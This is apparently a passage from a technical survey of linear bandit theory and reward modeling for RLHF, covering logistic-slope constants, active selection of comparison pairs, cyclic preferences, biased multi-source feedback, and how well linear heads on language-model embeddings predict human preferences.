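The slope of the logistic curve at a reward difference of D is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better output wins. This slope is also the Fisher information, which measures how much one comparison reveals about D. The last column below gives the number of comparisons of the same pair needed to estimate D with a standard error of 0.5.

| Reward difference | Better output wins | Slope | Comparisons needed |
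|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 602 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

When rewards differ by 5, raters almost always pick the better output, so their choices hardly distinguish a difference of 5 from one of 6. The constant κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope, which is about 150 if rewards can differ by 5. Ben Yahmed and colleagues note that rewards between −5 and 5, which can differ by 10, give a κ above 22,000.

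In a regret bound of order κd√T, a κ of 150 multiplies the number of comparisons needed for a given average regret by 150², or 22,500. Zhu and colleagues' offline bound has the same problem because it contains 1/γ. The slope of the logistic curve never exceeds ¼, so κ is at least 4, although Feng and Fu put it at 2. Wu and colleagues largely avoid a large κ by assuming rewards between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that means the best output beats the worst at most 73% of the time and κ is at most about 5.

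Ben Yahmed and colleagues remove κ from the main term of the bound. Their algorithm, GINOP, shows the pair of outputs that maximizes

estimated reward of y₁ + estimated reward of y₂ + uncertainty about the difference between them

An output paired with itself has no uncertainty, so the learner favors two distinct outputs early on. As the learner improves, both outputs approach the best one, so their rewards become nearly equal and the slope of the logistic function approaches ¼. Lopsided comparisons happen mainly in rounds with high regret. The proof uses this to derive an inequality of the form R ≤ a + b√R for the total regret R, where a is of order d√T and b² is of order κd³. Solving it gives a regret of order d√T + κd³, up to logarithmic factors. For large T, this matches the lower bound of d√T, so comparisons are as informative as scores.

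"Large" is a demanding condition for embeddings of realistic size. With κ = 150, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the older and newer bounds fall below T after these numbers of comparisons:

| Number of features, d | κd√T | d√T + κd³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 million | 150,000 |
| 100 | 225 million | 151 million |
| 2,048 | 94 billion | 1.3 trillion |

The new bound is better than the old one only when the number of rounds, T, exceeds about d⁴, where d is the number of features. That threshold is 10,000 rounds for 10 features and about 18 trillion for 2,048. In simulations with 10 features, 30 actions and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than Saha's algorithm and two other linear methods. The theory also compares the learner with the single best action in a fixed set, whereas a language model's possible outputs change with every prompt.

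### Choosing which pairs to label

Because some comparisons reveal much more than others, a developer can save labels by choosing the pairs carefully. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) do this in *Reviving The Classics* by maximizing the Fisher information about the weights. For a batch of comparisons, the information matrix is

Σ p(1 − p)·zzᵀ

where p is the predicted probability that the first output wins. They choose the batch with the largest determinant, known as a D-optimal design, which makes the volume of the confidence ellipsoid as small as possible. Searching every possible batch would take too long, so they use a linear approximation that gives each pair its own score and take the highest-scoring pairs.

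A larger z reveals more about the weights, but it usually also means a larger difference in reward, which shrinks the other factor in the matrix, p(1 − p). If a developer could lengthen z without changing its direction, the information would be proportional to D²p(1 − p). The most useful comparison in a given direction would therefore have a D of about 2.4, with the better output winning about 92% of the time.

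Shen and colleagues tested eight selection methods on prompts from two Anthropic datasets, on helpfulness and harmlessness. They computed embeddings with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and trained a small neural network on top, using its last hidden layer as φ. In each round they drew 500 prompts with 10 responses each, sampled 20,000 candidate pairs, had 125 to 1,000 of them labeled and retrained the network. They measured how well the network ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was. D-optimal selection gave the best and most stable results, and it worked better with small batches and frequent retraining.

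Comparing answers to different prompts also improved efficiency for all the methods in most cases. This fits the mathematics, since features of the prompt no longer cancel. However, the labels came from existing reward models, not people, so the experiment shows how efficiently one network can learn another's judgments, which may be closer to linear in such features than human judgments are.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal designs have the wrong goal. Their learner only has to predict which output wins in each pair, which is the sign of θ·z. If it already knows that θ·z lies between 1 and 5, further labels for that pair are wasted, even though the interval is wide. If θ·z lies between −0.2 and 0.6, the winner is still in doubt. Their greedy rule therefore labels the pair with the largest value of

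(half-width of the confidence interval) − |θ̂·z|

Suppose there are d pairs, each with its own coordinate, and the reward difference is 1 for every pair except one, where it is 0.1. A method that only narrows the intervals labels all pairs about equally often until the winner of the 0.1 pair is clear. That takes on the order of d/0.1² labels, or about 205,000 for d = 2,048. The greedy rule stops labeling each easy pair once its winner is clear, so it needs on the order of d + 1/0.1² labels, or about 2,100.

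Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm. The leading term in the number of labels it needs is within a constant factor of the minimum possible, ignoring logarithmic factors. The constant is about 19 when reward differences reach 5, again because of the logistic slope. But the algorithm starts with a warm-up phase that, by its formula, takes more than 200 billion comparisons for such rewards and 2,048 features.

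They tested the greedy rule on human labels from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, using frozen embeddings from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and a linear reward head. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five other methods. D-optimal selection did well early but improved little later, while choosing the pairs closest to a predicted tie started slowly and caught up. They then used the reward heads to choose among eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and scored the choices with two larger reward models. The greedy rule's choices scored higher on average than every other method's, but its lead over D-optimal selection was small and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

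Settling every near-tie may not be worth the labels for a bandit, because choosing the worse output of the hard pair in the example loses only 0.1. Zhao and Jun respond that a reward model should rank all responses correctly, not just find the best one. Whether that justifies the extra labels depends on how the developer will use the rankings.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Any model that gives each output a single reward implies that preferences are transitive. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the rewards would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible whatever the embedding or reward function. Such cycles can arise even when each rater's preferences are transitive. Suppose one rater ranks the outputs A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. If each comparison goes to one of the three at random, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability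 ⅔. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three outputs the same reward and predicts 50% for every comparison.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that can represent cycles in preferences. The probability that an output with embedding φ₁ beats one with embedding φ₂ is σ(φ₁ᵀMφ₂), where M is a skew-symmetric matrix (Mᵀ = −M). Swapping the outputs therefore reverses the sign of φ₁ᵀMφ₂, and an output compared with itself wins with a probability of 50%.

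Two dimensions are enough to produce the cycle. Suppose A, B and C have unit vectors 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The matrix M has 0.8 in its upper right corner, −0.8 in its lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. The score of A against B is then 0.8 × (1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5)), or about 0.69, so A beats B with probability σ(0.69), or about ⅔. Rotating all three vectors by 120 degrees leaves the scores unchanged, so B beats C and C beats A with the same probability.

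The bilinear model also includes the linear one. If every embedding has an extra coordinate equal to 1, a suitable M gives exactly θ·φ₁ − θ·φ₂. But the bilinear model has many more parameters. For 2,048 features, a general skew-symmetric matrix has about 2.1 million free entries, while the linear model has 2,048 weights. Lee and colleagues reduce the number of parameters by assuming that M has low rank, 2r, so that only a few patterns of preference matter.

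When preferences form a cycle, there may be no best output. The learner instead looks for a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time. In the example, it would produce each of the three outputs a third of the time. The regret in each round is ½ minus the learner's chance of winning against its strongest rival, adjusted for a regularization penalty like the KL penalty.

Lee and colleagues prove that this regret is at most proportional to the square of the error in the estimate of M. Earlier results of this kind relied on the formula for the best KL-regularized policy, but this one holds for any strongly convex penalty. Apart from logarithmic factors, a learner that acts greedily on its estimate has regret of order ηd⁴(log T)²/C or d²√(T/C), whichever is smaller, where C measures how well the available outputs cover the feature space. With d = 2,048 features, the second expression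 falls below T only after about 18 trillion comparisons, even if C is 1.

An alternative algorithm explores for a fixed period, fits a low-rank M and then keeps the resulting policy. Its regret is of order √(ηrT)/C² or r^(1/3)T^(2/3)/C^(4/3), so d does not appear explicitly. But the embeddings of real texts may hardly vary in most directions, which would make C tiny. A developer would probably have to reduce the embeddings to the directions that vary before either bound is useful.

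### Several imperfect sources of feedback

Developers often combine labels from crowdworkers, experts and other AI models, each with its own biases. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) analyze this in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*. In each of T rounds, M sources compare the learner's output with one from a fixed reference policy. Each source's probability of preferring the learner's output may differ from an ideal rater's, but for each source these differences add up to at most ω over the T rounds.

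Shi and colleagues prove that the obvious approach, averaging the labels and running an OFUL-type algorithm, has regret at least of order min(ω√T, T) on some problems. The bias shifts the regression estimate, but the confidence set allows only for random noise, so it may no longer contain the true parameter. Optimism then keeps leading the learner toward outputs that the bias favors. Adding more sources averages out the noise but does not remove a bias that they share.

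Their own algorithm gives less weight to comparisons the learner was very uncertain about, because a biased label distorts the estimate most where there are few others to correct it. Its regret is of order √(T/M) + ω, ignoring logarithms and factors for the complexity of the problem, and no algorithm can guarantee a lower order in T, M and ω. With a million rounds, four sources and ω = 100, this is about 600, compared with 100,000 for simple averaging, even though each source differs from the ideal by only 0.0001 per comparison on average.

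A bias that never fades is more serious. If every source favors flattering answers by one percentage point in every round, ω is 10,000 after a million rounds and keeps growing in proportion to T. The lower bound implies that no algorithm can guarantee an average loss that tends to zero, no matter how many such sources the developer adds.

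## Human preferences in frozen embeddings, 2024 to 2026

Researchers have mostly used pairwise accuracy to test how well a linear function of an embedding fits human judgments. This is the share of held-out comparisons in which a reward model ranks the preferred output higher. On a widely used set of human comparisons, linear heads on frozen embeddings score around 60%, against 50% for guessing. In a direct test, a nonlinear head on the same hidden states scored about two percentage points higher, a gap that implies errors far too large for the worst-case guarantees.

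### Why accuracy falls short of 100%

A reward model can have low accuracy because people disagree, because it was trained on too few comparisons, or because the reward isn't linear in the embedding, and only the last of these is misspecification.

Disagreement among raters can by itself explain why a reward model's accuracy falls well short of 100%. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) assume that the rewards of a model's replies to a prompt are normally distributed and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. They calculate that raters pick the higher-reward reply of two 67.5% of the time if the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and 77.8% of the time if it is 2. A reward model that predicted every reward exactly would match the raters' labels no more often than this, because the remaining labels favor the worse reply.

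Developers can estimate this ceiling by asking two people to label the same pairs, but their agreement rate can be lower than the ceiling. If each person picks the better output 80% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, but they agree on only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. They would also agree on 68% if the choice were obvious for 36% of the pairs and a coin flip for the rest, but then the ceiling would be 68% too.

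A shortage of data is easier to detect, since accuracy keeps rising as the developer adds comparisons. A researcher can isolate departures from linearity by training a linear head and a flexible one, such as a small neural network, on the same embedding, with enough data that neither is still improving. Suppose the accuracy ceiling is 72%, the flexible head scores 68% and the linear head scores 65%. The three-point gap between the heads arises because reward depends nonlinearly on the embedding. The four-point gap between the flexible head and the ceiling comes from distinctions that the embedding misses or that the flexible head cannot extract. Both nonlinearity and distinctions missing from the embedding add to the misspecification level ε.

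Even this comparison measures average error, while ε depends on the single worst output. Accuracy also depends only on the order of the scores. If the true reward is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the features, a linear head can rank every pair correctly even though no linear formula fits the rewards. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only the right order, since that is enough to pick the best output. This is true once learning is over, but during learning, LinUCB and OFUL also use the sizes of the predicted rewards to decide which outputs are still worth trying.

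### Predicting another model's judgments

Much of the work on small heads uses labels from an existing reward model instead of people, because these labels cost less and the experimenter can control their quality. In 2024, Sun and colleagues mainly compared Bradley–Terry training with an ordinary classifier that learns to label each reply as a winner or a loser. They did more than 12,000 runs, combining six language models, two datasets, three ways of sampling replies, six levels of label noise, three kinds of reward model, four amounts of data and five random seeds. They tested each reward model by using it to select one of N sampled replies (best-of-N), then scoring that reply with the model that had supplied the labels.

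Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, compared small heads trained on frozen embeddings with reward models that also train the language model. They took prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, had language models write ten replies to each, and embedded the replies in 2,048 dimensions with Gemma-2B, a small Google model. One head was a neural network with fewer than 600,000 parameters, and the other was LightGBM, which sums the outputs of many small decision trees. They varied the number of labeled pairs from 500 to 10,000 and the share of wrong labels from about 5% to 45%.

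On the harmlessness data, the small heads matched the fine-tuned models. On the helpfulness data, they trailed a fine-tuned Gemma-2B, which gained more from additional and cleaner labels. With few or very noisy labels, they did as well as Gemma-2B or better, and they beat a fine-tuned GPT-2, an older and smaller model, throughout. The small heads also trained far faster. With 10,000 examples, LightGBM took 8 seconds on a CPU, while Gemma-2B took 79 minutes on a GPU, even with a method that updates only a small set of added weights.

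These results suggest that the frozen embeddings contain much of the information that the labeling model used, at least about harmlessness. They do not test linearity, because the neural network and the trees are both nonlinear. They also do not show that the embeddings contain the information people care about, since the labeling model may ignore some of it.

### Linear heads on human comparisons

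The human labels usually come from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations in which a person chose between two final replies from an assistant. Only one person judged each pair, so the labels alone are not enough to estimate how often a second person would have agreed.

In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) trained a linear head on 32,000 pairs from this data and tested it on 8,000. The head has 2,048 weights plus a constant, and its input is the final hidden state of a frozen Gemma-2B-IT, a version of Gemma-2B that follows instructions. Their method adds noise during training so that the finished head reveals little about any one conversation. Accuracy was 58.9% with the strictest privacy setting and 59.7% with the loosest.

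Cho and Sun do not report accuracy without privacy noise. The noise was probably not the main limit on accuracy, though, since loosening the privacy budget fourfold gained only 0.8 points. They attribute the plateau to the frozen embedding, which a linear head cannot improve. Disagreement among raters or a shortage of data would produce the same plateau, because a looser privacy budget changes neither.

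Another linear reward model did better. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that it scored 66% on the Anthropic data, compared with 62% for a GPT-2 reward model with every layer trained. A linear model can therefore beat a fully trained network on human labels. But training all of GPT-2 changes the embedding as well as the head, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of linearity.

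*OR ELSE* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) reports 60–61% pairwise accuracy for a head on a frozen Llama-3.2-1B. The head is nonlinear, with a hidden layer and about a million parameters. The test pairs were among the 8,000 training pairs, so the figure is in-sample. With that much data and 2,048 features, a linear head fitted by least squares would rank about 72% of its own training pairs correctly even if the labels were random. The 60–61% therefore reflects the head's short training more than the quality of the embedding.

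HH-RLHF is also hard for fine-tuned networks. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, fine-tuned ten language models on it, and all had an AUC (the chance that a preferred reply scores higher than a rejected one) below 0.74. Adding four explicit features (length, toxicity, signs of refusal, and similarity between prompt and reply) raised the best AUC to 0.84. Since these features recovered part of the text-only models' shortfall, disagreement among raters cannot explain all of it.

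### Linear and nonlinear heads on the same hidden states

In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) makes the direct comparison on human labels. The frozen model is Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which passes each token through the same layers four times. Kirin takes the hidden states from the last pass and averages them over the final 384 tokens of the conversation, which gives 2,048 features. The training and test sets again contain 32,000 and 8,000 pairs from HH-RLHF.

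| Method | Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the longer reply | 1 | 51.8% |
| Linear head, all four passes | 8,192 | 60.6% |
| Linear head, last pass | 2,048 | 61.5% |
| Linear head, main directions of the last pass | 512 | 62.5% |
| Small neural network, main directions of the last pass | 512 | 64.9% |

The "main directions" are the 512 in which the hidden states vary most. Discarding the other 1,536 raised the linear head's accuracy, which suggests that it had too little training data. A near-even comparison has a Fisher information of about ¼, so with d features and n pairs, the random error in a predicted difference has a variance of about 4d/n. For 2,048 features and 32,000 pairs, this variance is 0.26, about half the variance of the differences a linear head could predict with unlimited data. By a rough calculation, this noise lowers the head's accuracy by two or three points,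 compared with less than one point for 512 features.

The neural network beat the linear head by 2.3 points, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.1. Both heads used the same 512 features and the same training pairs, so this gap is good evidence that preferences depend on these hidden states in a partly nonlinear way.

Comparing the network with the linear head also gives a rough lower limit on ε. If reward differences between paired replies are normally distributed, a head's accuracy above 50% is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the differences it captures. The network's 14.9 points correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.75, and the linear head's 12.5 points to about 0.63. The part that only the network captures then has a standard deviation of √(0.75² − 0.63²), or about 0.4. An error of that size turns an even choice into a predicted 60–40 split.

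The error in the difference between two rewards is at most 2ε, so ε is at least about 0.2 on the Bradley–Terry scale. With 512 features, ε√d is about 4.5, or six times the typical difference in reward between two replies. The worst-case guarantee is therefore uninformative for this embedding. Even if sampling noise explained half of the gap between the heads, ε would be at least 0.15. A linear bandit might still do well in practice, since the departures from linearity need not follow the harmful pattern that the worst case assumes.

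Kirin also trained a network that reads both replies together, so it can represent preferences that a single reward per reply cannot, such as cycles. It scored 65.6%, a lead of 0.7 points with an interval from 0.0 to 1.4, which is inconclusive under a rule Kirin set in advance. On this data, giving each reply its own reward seems to lose little accuracy.

The first version of this work reported a score of 95.2% for a network that read both replies. Kirin had always tested the network with the preferred reply first, and it had learned to favor whichever reply came first. In a rerun, it scored 94.9% in that order and 19.2% with the replies swapped. Averaging its outputs over both orders gives a score of 64.7%.

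The second version cut off the end of long conversations, where the two replies differ. This made the two texts identical in 7.7% of test pairs and lowered the linear head's accuracy by four to five points. Cho and Sun limited their texts to 256 tokens, which could also have lowered their accuracy if they cut from the end.

Kirin's comparison covers one family of models and one dataset. The embedding averages over many tokens, most of which may come from the shared conversation rather than the reply. Preferences could be more or less linear in another embedding.

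### Predicting right answers

Whether an answer is correct does not depend on who judges it, so disagreement between judges does not limit how accurately a classifier can predict correctness. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B attempt problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. They averaged the hidden states over each solution, reduced them to 50 dimensions and fitted a linear classifier to predict whether the solution was correct. The classifier's accuracy was about 80%, whichever layer they used. Llama-3.1-8B solves a little under half of such problems on its first try, so always predicting "wrong" would give an accuracy only slightly above 50%.

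Some of that 80% probably reflects the difficulty of the problems rather than the quality of the solutions. A classifier that only recognized hard problems would predict correctness fairly well, but it would not help in choosing among solutions to the same problem because it would give them all the same score.

Guo and colleagues therefore also tested selection. Their reward model, SWIFT, computes a linear reward and a linear "gate" for each token from the hidden states at all layers. A logistic function converts each gate into a weight, and the solution's score is the weighted average of its token rewards. Because of this weighting, the score is not strictly a linear function of a fixed embedding.

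When SWIFT chose among 64 solutions by Llama-3.1-8B to each MATH problem, it picked a correct one 62.6% of the time. A single solution by Llama was correct 47.2% of the time, and the best of six published reward models reached 53.4%. Those reward models have roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters each, while SWIFT has about 270,000. Across three solving models and three numbers of candidate solutions, SWIFT averaged 57.5% and the best published model averaged 52.9%.

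SWIFT had the advantage of training on the same kinds of problems, with 6,000 questions and eight solutions to each. But a 7-billion-parameter reward model that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on such data averaged only 51.1% on MATH. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, that model scored 88.4%, against 89.0% for SWIFT. SWIFT also uses the hidden states of the model that wrote the solution, which may reflect that model's uncertainty even where the text sounds confident, while a separate reward model uses only the text.

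*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compares linear and nonlinear heads on a related task, estimating the reward a model will earn during reinforcement learning. The inputs were hidden states from the prompt and reasoning of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, and measures of the model's uncertainty. Estimates from ridge regression, the linear head, had a correlation of 0.83 with the actual values. Seven neural networks of different sizes had correlations between 0.75 and 0.81, although the best of them had a slightly smaller average error than ridge regression (0.117 against 0.124).

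A nonlinear head helped Kirin predict human choices but gave no clear benefit for predicting correctness here. The two studies also differ in model, features and amount of data, so they do not establish that correctness is more linear than human preference.

### When higher accuracy does not bring better choices

Developers care more about the quality of the outputs a reward model selects than about its accuracy on someone else's preference pairs. That quality depends on the candidates as well as on the reward model. In an example from Cho and Sun, a user asks for the phone number of a company's chief executive. When their linear head chose among two or four replies from Gemma-2B-IT, it picked one with an invented number. With 8, 16 or 32 replies, it picked a refusal, the kind of answer the human rater had preferred.

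In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) train linear heads on Qwen3-VL, a frozen model that reads images and text. The heads learn without human preference labels, by scoring a caption from the web above a copy with a changed detail, such as a blue fence where the photograph shows a red one.

Accuracy depended heavily on which layer supplied the embedding. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a layer six below the top gave 5.8 points more accuracy than the last layer. This difference is more than twice the gap between Kirin's linear and nonlinear heads, though the two comparisons used different data. Kirin used hidden states from the end of the network, as did Cho and Sun, so their results may understate how accurate a linear head could be with another layer.

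Whether a frozen embedding is good enough also depends on which distinctions the training pairs require the reward to capture. On altered captions, a linear head on the frozen model matched a model with all its layers trained. But on 15,000 curated preference pairs, training the layers raised accuracy on one benchmark by 11 points, to 61.3%.

Li and colleagues then used the heads to choose among 16 outputs for each of 2,500 prompts, which asked for image captions or answers to questions about images. Benchmark accuracy did not predict which head would choose better. On hard questions where the model's most common answer was often wrong, the head on the 2-billion-parameter model chose correctly 3.6 points more often than the one on the 8-billion-parameter model, even though the larger model's head had higher benchmark accuracy. Picking the output with the highest probability under the language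 model worked about as well as using the better head.

Heads with similar accuracy on one benchmark could also represent different rewards. Two heads trained on different subsets of the altered captions scored 59.7% and 60.3% on one benchmark, but 72.0% and 78.4% on pairs that tested for hallucination, meaning claims that the image does not support.

Li and colleagues retrained a head on 3,462 pairs of the model's own outputs, with one output in each pair that had passed an automatic check and one that had failed it. The new head was 61.5% accurate on a standard benchmark, below the 66.9% and 68.2% of two earlier heads. But the captions it selected had a hallucination rate 5.1 points lower than the model's default output, while the earlier heads had brought no improvement. The same check supplied both the training labels and the hallucination rate, which counts only mentions of objects absent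 from the image, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error.

The benchmark pairs mostly contrast outputs from other models, but selection requires distinguishing one particular model's successes from its failures. A bandit automatically gets training data for this task because it learns from ratings of the outputs it chose.

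## Human preferences in preference-trained embeddings, 2024 to 2026

A standard reward model's score is linear in its last layer by design, but that layer may not work for new people, criteria or outputs. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers found that refitting a small set of weights on a trained network often raises accuracy, sometimes with as few as five examples. They mostly tested this on simulated users and benchmark categories rather than individual people.

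### Linear by construction

The reward head multiplies the last token's final hidden state, h, by a weight vector, w. Each layer adds its output to a running total that ends as h. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) uses this sum to split a reward into one contribution per component, each measured along w.

The split adds up correctly, but the layers that produce h are nonlinear and depend on one another. Nadaf examined one comparison in Skywork-Reward, an open model with 8 billion parameters. A component in the last layer contributed the most to the reward difference, 5.6 points, but replacing its output for the preferred reply with its output for the other reply barely changed the reward. The same replacement in the first layer changed the reward by 30.3 points.

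Nothing in training makes these layers preserve distinctions that the training comparisons do not require. In the extreme case, the last layer could hold a single number equal to the average rater's reward. For that rater, d = 1 and ε = 0, which is ideal for a linear bandit. But suppose the average rater values accuracy and friendliness equally, while a new user cares only about accuracy. A weight on that single number can only rescale or reverse it, so no weight can represent the new user's preferences.

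A good fit on the training outputs also puts almost no limit on ε for other outputs. The average error can be small even when a few errors are very large, and it does not include errors on outputs unlike any in the training data.

To restore the bandit guarantees, the developer has to freeze the trained network and fit θ to comparisons that were not used to train it. If the same comparisons are used for both, noise in their labels has already influenced φ when θ is estimated, and the confidence ellipsoid may be too small.

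### ArmoRM and weights that depend on the prompt

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 linear scores instead of one. The researchers took a Llama-3 8B reward model already trained on comparisons and froze everything below its head. They then used linear regression to fit 19 weight vectors, each to a different kind of rating, such as helpfulness, truthfulness, code style or verbosity. The ratings came from eight datasets with about 585,000 examples in total. People rated some of the examples and GPT-4 rated others.

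A second, nonlinear network takes the prompt as input and outputs a weight for each of the 19 scores. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues argue that fixed weights would be "too rigid". Safety should count heavily when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer, but hardly at all when a student asks for help with algebra.

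In the notation of linear bandits, ArmoRM replaces θ with θ(x), a mixture of 19 fixed vectors whose weights depend on the prompt. The reward is still linear in the last layer for any one prompt. It is also linear across prompts if the developer freezes the second network and uses the 19 scores, each multiplied by its weight for that prompt, as the embedding. ArmoRM's design is therefore an argument against using one θ on the last layer for all prompts, but not against linear bandits in general.

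ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it started from. Its accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on difficult chat comparisons and from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary chat. It is unclear how much the prompt-dependent weights contributed to these gains, because ArmoRM was also trained on new ratings and comparisons, and Wang, Xiong and colleagues report no version with fixed weights. The last layer's hidden state already depends on the prompt, so a single θ might capture some of the same effect.

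The labels on the 19 scores could also help a developer see why a reply got a high reward. But most of the scores were strongly correlated with verbosity, so a high "helpfulness" score partly reflected the reply's length. To correct this, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, choosing the multiple that made that score's correlation with verbosity zero on a reference dataset.

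Nadaf later looked for six concepts, including agreement, formality and hedging, in ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward. For each one, Nadaf found a direction in the hidden states that separates replies with more of the concept from replies with less, then measured the cosine between that direction and the reward's weight vector. The cosines were between 0.245 and 0.340 for Skywork-Reward but at most 0.080 for ArmoRM. Nadaf concluded that ArmoRM's reward does not align cleanly with any single concept.

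This is weak evidence about the labels. ArmoRM has no single weight vector, so Nadaf used the average of its 19, which matches the model's behavior only for a prompt that weights all the scores equally. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.080 is small but well above chance. Moving the hidden state along a concept's direction also changed ArmoRM's reward only about 1% as much as Skywork-Reward's, but ArmoRM's rewards span a much smaller range. A unit step toward helpfulness changed the reward by about 10% of the typical gap between paired replies in ArmoRM and 13% in Skywork-Reward.

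Ordinary comparisons are a poor test of a score's label because the preferred reply is usually better in several ways. For example, an accurate "safety" score may not predict a rater's choice when the rater chose a reply for its clarity. Pairs of replies that differ in only one quality are a better test.

### ProbeRM and its ablations

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, using a reward model with five scores. They adapted two Qwen3 language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to 95,017 comparisons, then froze them. Two stronger AI models rated 18,800 replies from 1 to 5 on accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. For each quality, the researchers fitted a linear function of the hidden states to the average of the two ratings, with a logistic curve to keep the output between 1 and 5. The reward is the plain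 average of the five scores, so their weights are the same for every prompt.

On RewardBench 2, which mostly requires ranking a correct reply above three incorrect ones, ProbeRM scored 68.2% with the smaller model and 69.5% with the larger one, while ArmoRM scored 65.4%. These results show that a reward model can be competitive without prompt-dependent weights. They do not settle whether fixed weights are better, because the two systems differ in their underlying models and training data.

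The researchers also removed parts of the system and averaged the results over four benchmarks:

| Version | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Five scores, adapted model | 66.0% | 68.1% |
| One overall score, adapted model | 65.9% | 67.0% |
| Five scores, last layer only | 65.2% | 67.9% |
| Five scores, model without adaptation | 64.7% | 66.0% |
| Reward head from the adaptation step | 61.3% | 62.5% |

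Adapting the model to 95,017 comparisons improved the embedding by only 1.3 to 2.1 points. The choice of labels for fitting the final weights mattered more. Even without adaptation, a model with final weights fitted to the AI ratings beat the reward head trained on comparisons by about 3.5 points. Splitting the score into five parts and using several layers each added about a point at most, so most of that gain probably came from the AI ratings.

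Those ratings are not human judgments. Only one benchmark in the set has fresh human labels, from professional teachers who judged 1,000 pairs of educational replies. ProbeRM predicted the teachers' choices 61.5% and 64.4% of the time, with a sampling error of about 1.5 points. The best of the other scalar reward models reached 56.5%.

To check the five labels, Wang, Wu and colleagues had an AI model damage one quality at a time in 200 good replies, and people corrected the edits. The score for the damaged quality fell the most in every case, but the size of the fall varied widely. Damage to clarity lowered the clarity score by 0.93 and the compliance score by 0.86, so the scores are far from independent. Damage to accuracy lowered the accuracy score by only 0.15. The edits may not have been equally severe, but a learner that maximized this reward could gain more by writing more clearly than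 by correcting factual errors.

ProbeRM's embedding would also require a bandit to collect many judgments. It joins hidden states from six layers into a vector of 30,720 numbers for the smaller model and 49,152 for the larger. With 30,720 features, the d√T bound becomes informative only after about 940 million judgments, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Weights that depend on the person

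Suppose 51% of users prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that a single reward model can at best satisfy the 51%. They instead give each person h a separate weight vector on shared features:

reward for person h = w_h·φ(x, y)

During training, the network learns φ and each rater's weights together from comparisons labeled by rater. For a new user, the developer freezes φ and fits only that user's weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression on a few comparisons. Learning separate weights for each rater encourages φ to represent distinctions on which raters disagree. If training averaged over all raters, opposite preferences could cancel and remove the signal needed to learn those distinctions.

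Barreto and colleagues tested this with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 60,829 pairs of replies. They simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties, such as length or the number of adverbs. The network never saw these properties directly. With 32 learned features and ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, the model predicted about 70% of the users' choices. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model, trained without distinguishing between raters, did no better than leaving it unchanged. Small nonlinear networks also did poorly, probably because ten comparisons were too few for their parameters.

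The simulated preferences were constructed to be exactly linear in 13 properties, so the experiment shows that a network can recover such a structure but not that human preferences have it. In a second experiment, eight or ten existing reward models stood in for users, and the researchers kept only examples on which at least three of them disagreed with the majority. After 50 comparisons from a held-out reward model, the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. Each of these reward models reflects an average over many people, so it may leave out much of the disagreement between individuals.

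Barreto and colleagues also work out how to spend a labeling budget. With m raters and n comparisons from each, the gap between a model's training error and its error on new people is, for large m, of order

√((A/n + B)/m)

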